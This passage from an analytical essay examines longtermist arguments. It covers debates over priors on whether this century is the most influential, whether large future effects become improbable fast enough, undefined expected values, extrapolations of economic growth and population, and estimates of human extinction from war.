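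MacAskill's main argument against Parfit relies on a prior. If civilisation lasts for n centuries, he gives each century a 1/n probability of being the most influential. He takes a long future to be a million centuries, so the prior for this century is one in a million. *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential*, a reply to his first version of the argument, agrees that such a low prior would be grounds for suspicion of the claim that this century is the most influential, but rejects the prior.

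In his later chapter, MacAskill (2022) also argues that people's ability to influence events has been growing and will probably keep growing, so the most influential time is probably still to come. One counterargument is that today's fast economic growth can't last. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill was sympathetic to this, but thought it showed only that the most important time might fall within the next few thousand years.

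Toby Ord objected that the prior shouldn't be the same for every century. Extinction and the permanent fixing of values can each happen only once, so the probability should be higher for earlier centuries. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has the same unknown chance in every period, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after n periods without the event, its chance in the next period is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives one in 2,002 for this century. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years, because more people means more chances for something decisive to happen. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so he put the chance at about one in 20.

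The table shows how strongly new evidence would have to favour the claim to bring someone with each prior to a given level of belief. MacAskill called 10 percent "significant" in his 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*

| Prior | Probability before other evidence | Evidence needed for 10 percent | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 110,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
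| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 220 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 2 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The choice of prior therefore determines the conclusion for anyone with moderately strong evidence. Someone who can't choose between the priors and gives Ord's last figure a weight of only 10 percent gets a probability of about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times MacAskill's.

MacAskill replied that the two priors measure different things. Ord's is the chance that a decisive event happens this century, but people alive at the time may be unable to influence it. MacAskill also said that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person to live would have to believe they had a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions would follow. If exactly three people will ever live, the chances that each is the most influential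 add up to only three quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for such questions, only for events that can't happen again or cases where nobody knows how many people will follow. He thought MacAskill's prior proved too much, because it gave extinction in the next century almost no chance.

MacAskill also objected that Ord's answer depends on when the counting starts. Starting with the first mammals, about two million centuries ago, gives one in two million, which is lower than MacAskill's own figure, while starting with the industrial revolution gives more than 20 percent. But MacAskill's prior depends just as heavily on when civilisation ends, which nobody knows. Ord suggested first judging how long each kind of event would take to have an even chance of happening, then using Laplace's rule only to update that judgement as time passes. This makes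 the rule less arbitrary, but the answer then depends mostly on the initial judgement.

Andreas Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. He describes the prior as an instruction to reason as if we were a random sample of observers. But if 10²¹ people will ever live, a random person has only about one chance in ten billion of being among the first 100 billion, and we are roughly that early. Someone who accepts both the random sample and the vast future has already accepted a much greater coincidence than living in the most influential of a million centuries. Once they know they are early, the remaining question is whether early people have more influence than later ones.

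Evidence on that question could change MacAskill's prior a lot. He accepted that the present is unusual in several ways, such as the small population and the early stage of civilisation, and that models in which those features matter would override the prior. His probability would rise if someone gave a persuasive account of how this century's decisions could bind all later ones, and fall if there were signs that later generations could easily reverse them. Ord's prior falls only slowly as centuries pass without a decisive event. It would fall faster if people learned that permanent changes are much harder to cause than they seem, or that humanity had already survived many periods as dangerous as this one.

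One commenter thought history was already evidence against priors like MacAskill's, because they would have made it very unlikely that the first journey to the Moon would happen in humanity's first million years. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have made it unlikely that such things took so long. That commenter also distinguished between when something first happens and when it peaks. For example, the first person named Steve probably lived long before the year with the most Steves. Because a decisive event is a first occurrence and the most influential time is a peak, evidence about one bears only indirectly on the other.

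### Whether large effects become improbable fast enough

In a paper on the scope of longtermism, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that few of the choices people face offer the enormous expected benefits that longtermism requires. One reason, which he calls *rapid diminution*, is that the probability of a long-run effect usually falls quickly as its size grows. He also argues that for many actions, the evidence doesn't show whether the distant effects would be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms cancel out. He allows exceptions, and considers tracking dangerous asteroids a plausible one.

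Rapid diminution is closely related to Karnofsky's criterion that probability must fall faster than impact rises. In Tarsney's steady-state model, the value of a successful project is roughly proportional to 1/r, so a tenfold fall in r multiplies the value by ten. Probability then falls fast enough only if a future that is ten times safer is more than ten times less likely. In the cubic model, the value is proportional to 1/r⁴ over much of its range, so that future would have to be more than 10,000 times less likely.

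A donor who thinks every value of r between 0 and 0.01 is equally likely fails both tests. Under this prior, a future ten times safer is exactly ten times less likely. This gives the value a tail exponent of 1 in the steady-state model and only 0.25 in the cubic model. The final date T keeps the expected value finite, but the donor's decision depends mostly on futures near that limit.

Thorstad could reply that r can't be close to zero, since even a very safe civilisation might eventually have been replaced by another. Tarsney thinks replacements appear at most once per million years, but he sees no clear reason to rule out extremely small values of r. Estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise elsewhere in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Even if r had a minimum of one event every ten million years, the cubic model wouldn't support rapid diminution, because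 the research would still be worth more than a billion times as much as the health programmes.

Thorstad has also challenged the idea that today's high extinction risk will soon be followed by lasting safety. Suppose each century is worth v and carries a constant extinction risk q. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/q. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by q, so the expected gain is q × v/q = v, or one century's worth of value. The gain is the same whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, because removing a higher risk improves the chance of survival more, but the future is also likely to be shorter.

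The gain is much larger if the risk falls after this century. If the risk is 20 percent this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, removing this century's risk gains 0.2 × 10,000v, or 2,000v. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, pointed out that even a 1 percent chance of such a fall is enough to support longtermism. In this example, that chance would add 20v to the expected gain, far more than the other 99 percent contributes. Chappell criticised Thorstad for treating it as enough to show that the favourable model was probably false.

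Thorstad replied that such arguments rely on assigning "nontrivial" probabilities to strong claims while giving little evidence for them. As a joke, he invented a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to carols. If every possible future should get a 1 percent chance by default, this one should too, but two hundred incompatible futures can't each have a 1 percent chance because their probabilities would add up to 200 percent.

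Chappell replied that his 1 percent was only an illustration, and that Thorstad needed arguments for a negligible probability just as much as others needed arguments for a larger one. A commenter argued that lasting safety differs from the carols because it could come about in many ways, and because people generally want to avoid disasters and are likely to work towards that for as long as they exist. These reasons make the probability higher than that of an arbitrary future, but they don't supply a number. In the example above, a sceptic who claims that lasting safety adds less than v would have to defend a probability below one in 2,000.

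Another commenter, who agreed with Thorstad, suggested that a project's effect on the probability of a future worth v might fall in proportion to e^(−v). For a future of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, this makes the contribution to expected value about 10^(−6 × 10⁵¹). Like Karnofsky's normal curve, this model wrongly turns a reasonable belief that vast effects are hard to achieve into near-certainty that they are impossible. Chappell objected that it was only one model and that others deserved some weight.

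The commenter answered that people who guess those weights often ignore how much is at stake. Suppose somebody asks young children how gravity changes with distance, and 60 percent choose the correct exponent of −2, 20 percent choose −20, and 20 percent choose −200. The weighted average is about −45, which is useless, even though the most popular answer was right. The example is a good warning against treating guesses as evidence. But nobody has measurements that settle how safe humanity will be in a million years, as physicists do for the exponent of gravity.

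### When the future has no expected value

All of these arguments assume that the future has an expected value to calculate. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that it may not have one, even if every possible outcome has a finite value. One of his examples is the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with a probability of 1/2, −2 with a probability of 1/4, 8/3 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

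1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives 1.04, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

Another example gives each possible value v of the future a probability density of

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²))

This is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has a power-law tail on both sides. The chance of a value above X is about 1/(πX), so the tail exponent is 1, exactly Karnofsky's threshold. The good half of the distribution adds an infinite amount to the average and the bad half subtracts an infinite amount, which leaves the average undefined. The earlier power-law priors left out harm, so their average could be infinite but not undefined.

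Limiting how good or bad the future can be restores an average, but that average depends on the ratio between two unknown limits. If the limits are equally far from zero, the average is 0. If the upper limit is ten times as far from zero as the lower one, the average is about 0.73, whether the limits are in the millions or around 10⁵⁰.

Tarsney's models give a finite answer because e^(−rt) eventually falls faster than the number of settled stars can grow, and because he assumes a final date. But he set aside the possibility of a civilisation that lasts forever, and a person who isn't certain of his models can't rely on that answer. Wilkinson points out that even a very small probability of playing the Pasadena game, which has no defined expected value, leaves a person's prospects undefined, since an undefined number multiplied by one in a billion is still undefined.

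He doesn't think this proves that the real future is like that. Perhaps we know that no physical process could run such a game, in which case its probability is zero. It may also be reasonable to give every possible *outcome* some probability without giving some to every possible *distribution* of outcomes. He puts more weight on another argument that starts from a date so distant that nobody has specific evidence about anything after it. It would be wildly overconfident to rule out humanity surviving until then. He models life after that date as separate settlements that can found new ones, and argues that the evidence supports a distribution with no expected value.

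If he is right, the usual calculation can't rank existential-risk research above or below health programmes, because both affect the same future. Under expected value theory alone, no action would be better than another, and an action couldn't even be compared with an identical copy of itself.

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to extend the theory. One is to compare two actions in each possible circumstance and average the differences, so that a Pasadena game with one extra life saved is better than the same game without it. Wilkinson argues that none of the existing proposals can handle the distribution we actually face, and offers a stronger rule that he says supports an even stronger form of longtermism. As an alternative, he considers risk aversion, which can give a definite value to a prospect whose value is otherwise undefined. Some kinds of risk aversion could undermine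 longtermism instead.

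## Can past trends be extended to outcomes never yet observed?

Nobody has a record of events that would undo the benefit of saving a civilisation, so Tarsney had to guess how often they occur. Where records exist, forecasters can fit a curve to them and extend it beyond the data. Economists have done this with growth, and people who study catastrophes have done it with deaths in war. But several curves often fit the past about equally well and lead to very different predictions further out.

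### Why steady growth has to end

A forecast that the world economy will keep growing by a few percent a year sounds cautious, because it has done so for as long as anyone can remember. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky worked out where this leads. At 2 percent a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it is

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Karnofsky estimated that our galaxy contains at most 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, using a high figure for its mass and treating every atom as hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's. People couldn't fetch material from other galaxies in time, even at the speed of light. The exact number of atoms hardly matters, since a limit a million times higher would delay the problem by only about 700 years.

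Energy limits growth sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, energy use that grew by 2 percent a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. The heat from that energy use would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years.

Karnofsky wrote *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* to answer readers who objected that people might keep finding more valuable ways to use the same materials. The objection has some force, because the value of a film doesn't depend on how many atoms it takes to store it. Karnofsky had already accepted that several world economies per atom were imaginable, but only if society changed far more than it has in all of history. So anyone who forecasts 8,200 years of steady growth is also predicting a change of that size.

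Karnofsky expected growth to fade out, to speed up until it reached the limits, or to end in a catastrophe. Faster growth would reach the limits sooner, and an economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years. The number of atoms doesn't make any of these futures more likely than the others, and it allows several more centuries of 2 percent growth, but it does limit how common centuries like this one can be. MacAskill spread his prior over a million centuries, but only about 80 more can have growth as fast as today's, unless long declines make room for more.

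### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth hasn't been steady over the long run. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation:

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

Here N is the population, t is time, and a and k are constants that the data determine. If k is 0, the population grows by the same percentage every year. If k is above 0, a larger population grows by a larger percentage, perhaps because more people have more ideas. The solution is then

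N(t) = 1/(ak(t₀ − t))^(1/k)

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. Each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. The best fit for k was about 1, so each doubling takes half as long. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many fit into 2,000 years.

Time magazine reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen. Yet the population kept up with his curve for decades. Umpleby's list of papers about the forecast includes one from 1987 called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, it fell behind around 2000, and a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

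The problem was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total. When k is 1, the curve's annual growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), or about 3 percent in 1994, but the real rate had peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968. Participants at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna are due to compare the forecast with the actual population on that day.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The oldest are very rough, and the first multiplies a guess of 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. By his figures, output grows about 61-fold each time the time left until then falls to a tenth of its earlier value.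 This implies a k of about 0.56, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last.

Roodman then added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, hoping to make infinity possible but not inevitable. In 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the timing of the economic take-off varied by thousands of years. Starting from 2019, the model gave a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a one in 10⁶⁹ chance that the explosion would never happen.

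Roodman points out in a note that this last figure assumes the model has the right structure, and he found evidence that it doesn't. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which would happen for three given dates only once in 1,000 tries. The four observations since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it recently.

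### What Roodman concluded from an impossible forecast

Roodman took the curve seriously partly because standard economic theory can produce one like it. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills double over a generation, output doubles. If technology doubles too, each input becomes twice as productive, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each factor grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling all four factors multiplies output by nine, to 36. If the pattern continues for another generation, each factor grows from 6 to 42 and output reaches 1,764.

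The economist Robert Solow's influential model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in research. Growth in the model is steady only because of this assumption. Roodman thought it implausible that a society's wealth would have no effect on how fast its technology improves.

He took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that his model leaves out something that has become important, as physical theories sometimes do when they predict infinities. For example, new inventions take time to spread, which would prevent infinite growth but not extremely fast growth. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated boom ended in a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or crash, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of a surge.

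One objection is that the process behind past growth has changed. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who then had more ideas. In most of the world, people now have fewer children as they grow richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change helps explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the constant growth in income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. Karnofsky suggested that sufficiently advanced AI could restore the feedback from output to ideas, because a richer world could then make more minds to do research. If so, a growth explosion depends on whether AI can do the work of researchers, which data on ancient output cannot settle. According to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, Davidson concluded that explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year)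 by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain."

Recent growth provides a partial test. On Roodman's fitted curve, the economy would be growing by about 8.5 percent a year in 2026. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth by 2043, while standard forecasts are for about 3 percent or less. The economy could still accelerate suddenly, but that would need a cause such as AI and wouldn't show that the curve had been right.

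### Karnofsky's later view of a vast future

Karnofsky relied on physical possibility more directly in another 2021 essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He thought there was a good chance that this century would bring technology for settling the galaxy, and admitted that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur. But he argued that the alternatives are nearly as strange. Even if the technology is 100,000 years away, we are still at the very start of a change that could last billions of years, since 100,000 years takes up less than a pixel on his timeline of the galaxy.

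Someone who thinks people will never settle the galaxy needs to be very confident about something else, such as the limits of technology, the choices of all later generations or human extinction. Karnofsky put the combined probability of such obstacles above 50 percent, but said he "would feel very weird claiming they're collectively overwhelmingly likely".

Shulman made much the same argument against Karnofsky's prior in 2011, and Karnofsky replied that the prior was about actions, not the future. By 2021, Karnofsky was himself arguing that ruling out a vast future would require extraordinary confidence. He also wrote that he had doubted such claims for many years, probably mainly because they seemed wild.

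So he had given up one reason for scepticism, that a claim is suspect if it gives our own time an extraordinary place in history. But he hadn't retracted the Bayesian adjustment. Neither 2021 essay mentions the 2011 posts, and a donor can expect a vast future while still distrusting a rough estimate of how one charity will affect it. He also suggested that ordinary good works might have tiny effects that last 100,000 years and then grow to a galactic scale, which resembles his earlier argument about flow-through effects. The log-normal prior he once called "quite defensible" is harder to reconcile with his later view, unless ordinary actions influence the far future about as strongly as he suggested.

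Karnofsky's argument is consistent with either a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance that humans will settle the galaxy, and he wasn't sure that settling it would be good. He said he would change his mind if astronomers found intelligent life elsewhere, because he would suspect that whatever had kept it from spreading would stop us too.

### Estimating extinction from past wars

Stephen Clare, who has written about the risk of a third world war, estimated about a 1 percent chance that a war causes human extinction this century, or 0.0124 percent a year. He used a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller had fitted to past wars. Under that power law, about three wars in 10,000 would kill at least eight billion people.

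Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that the true tail falls faster. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he used yearly records of soldiers' deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population. In the worst year, soldiers' deaths came to 0.15 percent, which he doubled to 0.3 percent by assuming that equally many civilians died. To reach extinction, the fitted curve has to extend to a death rate more than 300 times higher than any in the data.

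He fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years, about 20 data points. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) repeated the analysis with records from 1400 to 2000 that include civilians. The table gives some of his results. The generalised Pareto is a family of curves that includes the power law and curves whose tails end at a maximum.

| Data | Curve | Chance of extinction per year |
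|---|---|---|
| 1816–2014, worst tenth of years | Power law | 0.0122 percent |
| 1816–2014, worst tenth of years | Generalised Pareto | 0 |
| 1816–2014, worst tenth of years | Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1816–2014, worst tenth of years | Mean of the same 100 curves | 0.13 percent |
| 1400–2000, worst tenth of years | Power law | too small to register |
| 1400–2000, worst tenth of years | Generalised Pareto | 0.035 percent |
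| 1400–2000, worst 48 percent of years | Power law | about 0.012 percent |
| 1400–2000, worst 32 years | Power law | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

For the first data set, Grilo preferred the median, which is one extinction in about 16 trillion years. The results give little reason to trust any single figure. Changing the data reversed the order of the power law and the generalised Pareto, although Grilo considered the second generalised Pareto a poor fit. In the first analysis, 102 curves each explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation, but their estimates ranged from 0 to 15.7 percent a year. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, called the calculations "fun, but they are not science" and told Grilo that this measure of fit is a poor guide for heavy-tailed data.

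In 2024 Grilo put more weight on the worst 32 years, where the tail falls steeply. But the older records are incomplete, so he corrected them using guesses by the historian who compiled them. The correction multiplies the recorded deaths for 1630 by nearly 12 and places all the worst years in the first half of the seventeenth century, around the Thirty Years' War. Many of the 32 data points may therefore come from a single war, and they are far from independent.

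A war can't kill more people than exist, so a power law, which has no upper limit, must fail somewhere. Grilo thought the steep fall was to be expected for this reason. But the data thin out above about 0.1 percent of the population, and a limit at 100 percent doesn't explain a fall that starts at a level a thousand times lower.

He also rejected the highest estimates because people would probably not have survived risks that high. At 5 percent a year, the chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 would have been about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same test can't rule out the power law, since a risk of 0.0122 percent a year gives a 93 percent chance of surviving those six centuries.

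### Whether to use the median or the mean

In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a reader argued that Grilo should have taken the mean of his 100 curves, which is about 20 billion times higher than the median. If exactly one of the curves is right and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct probability. Grilo replied that a few extreme results would then determine the answer. In one ordering of his curves, the first 33 had a mean of about 10⁻¹³, and adding the 34th raised it to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

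Grilo defended the median by quoting Karnofsky's 2011 result that more extreme estimates can count for less. That result relies on a bell-shaped prior and an error as large as the estimate, and he hadn't shown that either condition holds for rival models of war. A high estimate of risk might come from a bad model or from one that correctly describes a heavy tail. The median hardly depends on how high the estimates from the high-risk curves are.

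But the mean isn't clearly better here. The 111 types of curve came from a standard software library, and nobody believes they are all equally plausible descriptions of war. Someone has to judge which ones make sense. Clare gave a reason to keep the power law under consideration, which is that Braumoeller had offered some theoretical support for it.

### When new weapons change the process

Clare conceded that his estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but thought Grilo's was far too low. He doubted that past and future wars come from the same distribution. He thought the Second World War was so large partly because armies could fight across the world with machine guns and bombs, whereas about a third of the data predates 1900. Nuclear weapons and advances in biology have since changed how much damage a war can do.

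Grilo answered that weapons had also improved between 1400 and 2000, without any clear rise in the share of people killed. He added that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89 percent since its peak in 1962, and that destructive weapons may deter people from fighting. These are reasons not to assume that more powerful weapons always cause more deaths. But his data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Deterrence could make wars rarer while making the worst one much deadlier, and the record of past deaths would not show that danger until such a war happened.

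Another commenter applied the method to asteroids. Extrapolating from asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would make an impact that killed a billion people look astronomically unlikely. Grilo replied that his method suits wars better because they have come much closer to causing extinction than recent asteroids have, and that the risk of extinction from asteroids really is tiny. His reply doesn't address an impact that kills a billion people. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs put the annual chance of such an impact at 10⁻⁸ or more, and scientists know this from studying impacts rather than from counting deaths.

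Studying how a nuclear war would kill people is harder, and it hasn't produced agreement. Grilo estimates the annual chance that nuclear war causes extinction at 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 9,000 times lower than the figure he attributes to Ord. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, since a war could, for example, wreck international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that every route to extinction involves events that are unprecedented or have historically been very improbable, which leaves deep uncertainty.

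Grilo called 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a prior and said it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but he still thought a much higher estimate would require extraordinary evidence. If the prior were certain to be right, raising the estimate to one in 100,000 would take evidence favoring the higher figure by about 160 million to one. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that new weapons have changed the process, and that the risk in that case is a tenth of Clare's original figure. The annual probability is then already about one in eight million. A curve fitted to past wars may be adequate for estimating the next ordinary war but not for estimating an outcome never yet observed.

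### What forecasting records can settle

A good record of past forecasts might show which kind of model to trust. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check. A forecast from 1964, for instance, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable." Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether someone who was right half the time had been 50 percent confident, which would be a good result, or 90 percent confident, which would be a bad one. And without a simple method for comparison, a forecaster can look impressive by predicting only easy things.

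The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked political experts to forecast events up to 25 years ahead. The results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly covered forecasts of five years or less. Accuracy fell towards chance as the forecast range lengthened, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from other people's accounts. Tetlock and colleagues have since published further evidence from the longer forecasts, according to a March 2023 update to the review.

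People still disagree about how accurate long-range forecasts have been. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Long-range forecasting* lists Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, but others have judged the record quite bad. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* thought the general question was badly posed, since some things are obviously predictable far ahead and others obviously aren't.

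Even an excellent record of 25-year political forecasts wouldn't show which model of war is right. If the annual risk of extinction is 0.0122 percent, humanity has about a 98.8 percent chance of surviving the next century. If it is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, survival is practically certain. A century without extinction would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.012 to one, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record it. Large wars short of extinction would be more informative, but they are also rare. Under Clauset's power law, there is an even chance of a war with a billion battle deaths in the next 1,339 years.

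Growth models are easier to test, because their predictions for the next few decades differ. If growth is still about 3 percent in 2063, the end of Roodman's range, his curve will have failed, as von Foerster's did. But a forecast of 2 percent growth could stay accurate for centuries, and that would be no evidence that such growth could last for 8,200 years.
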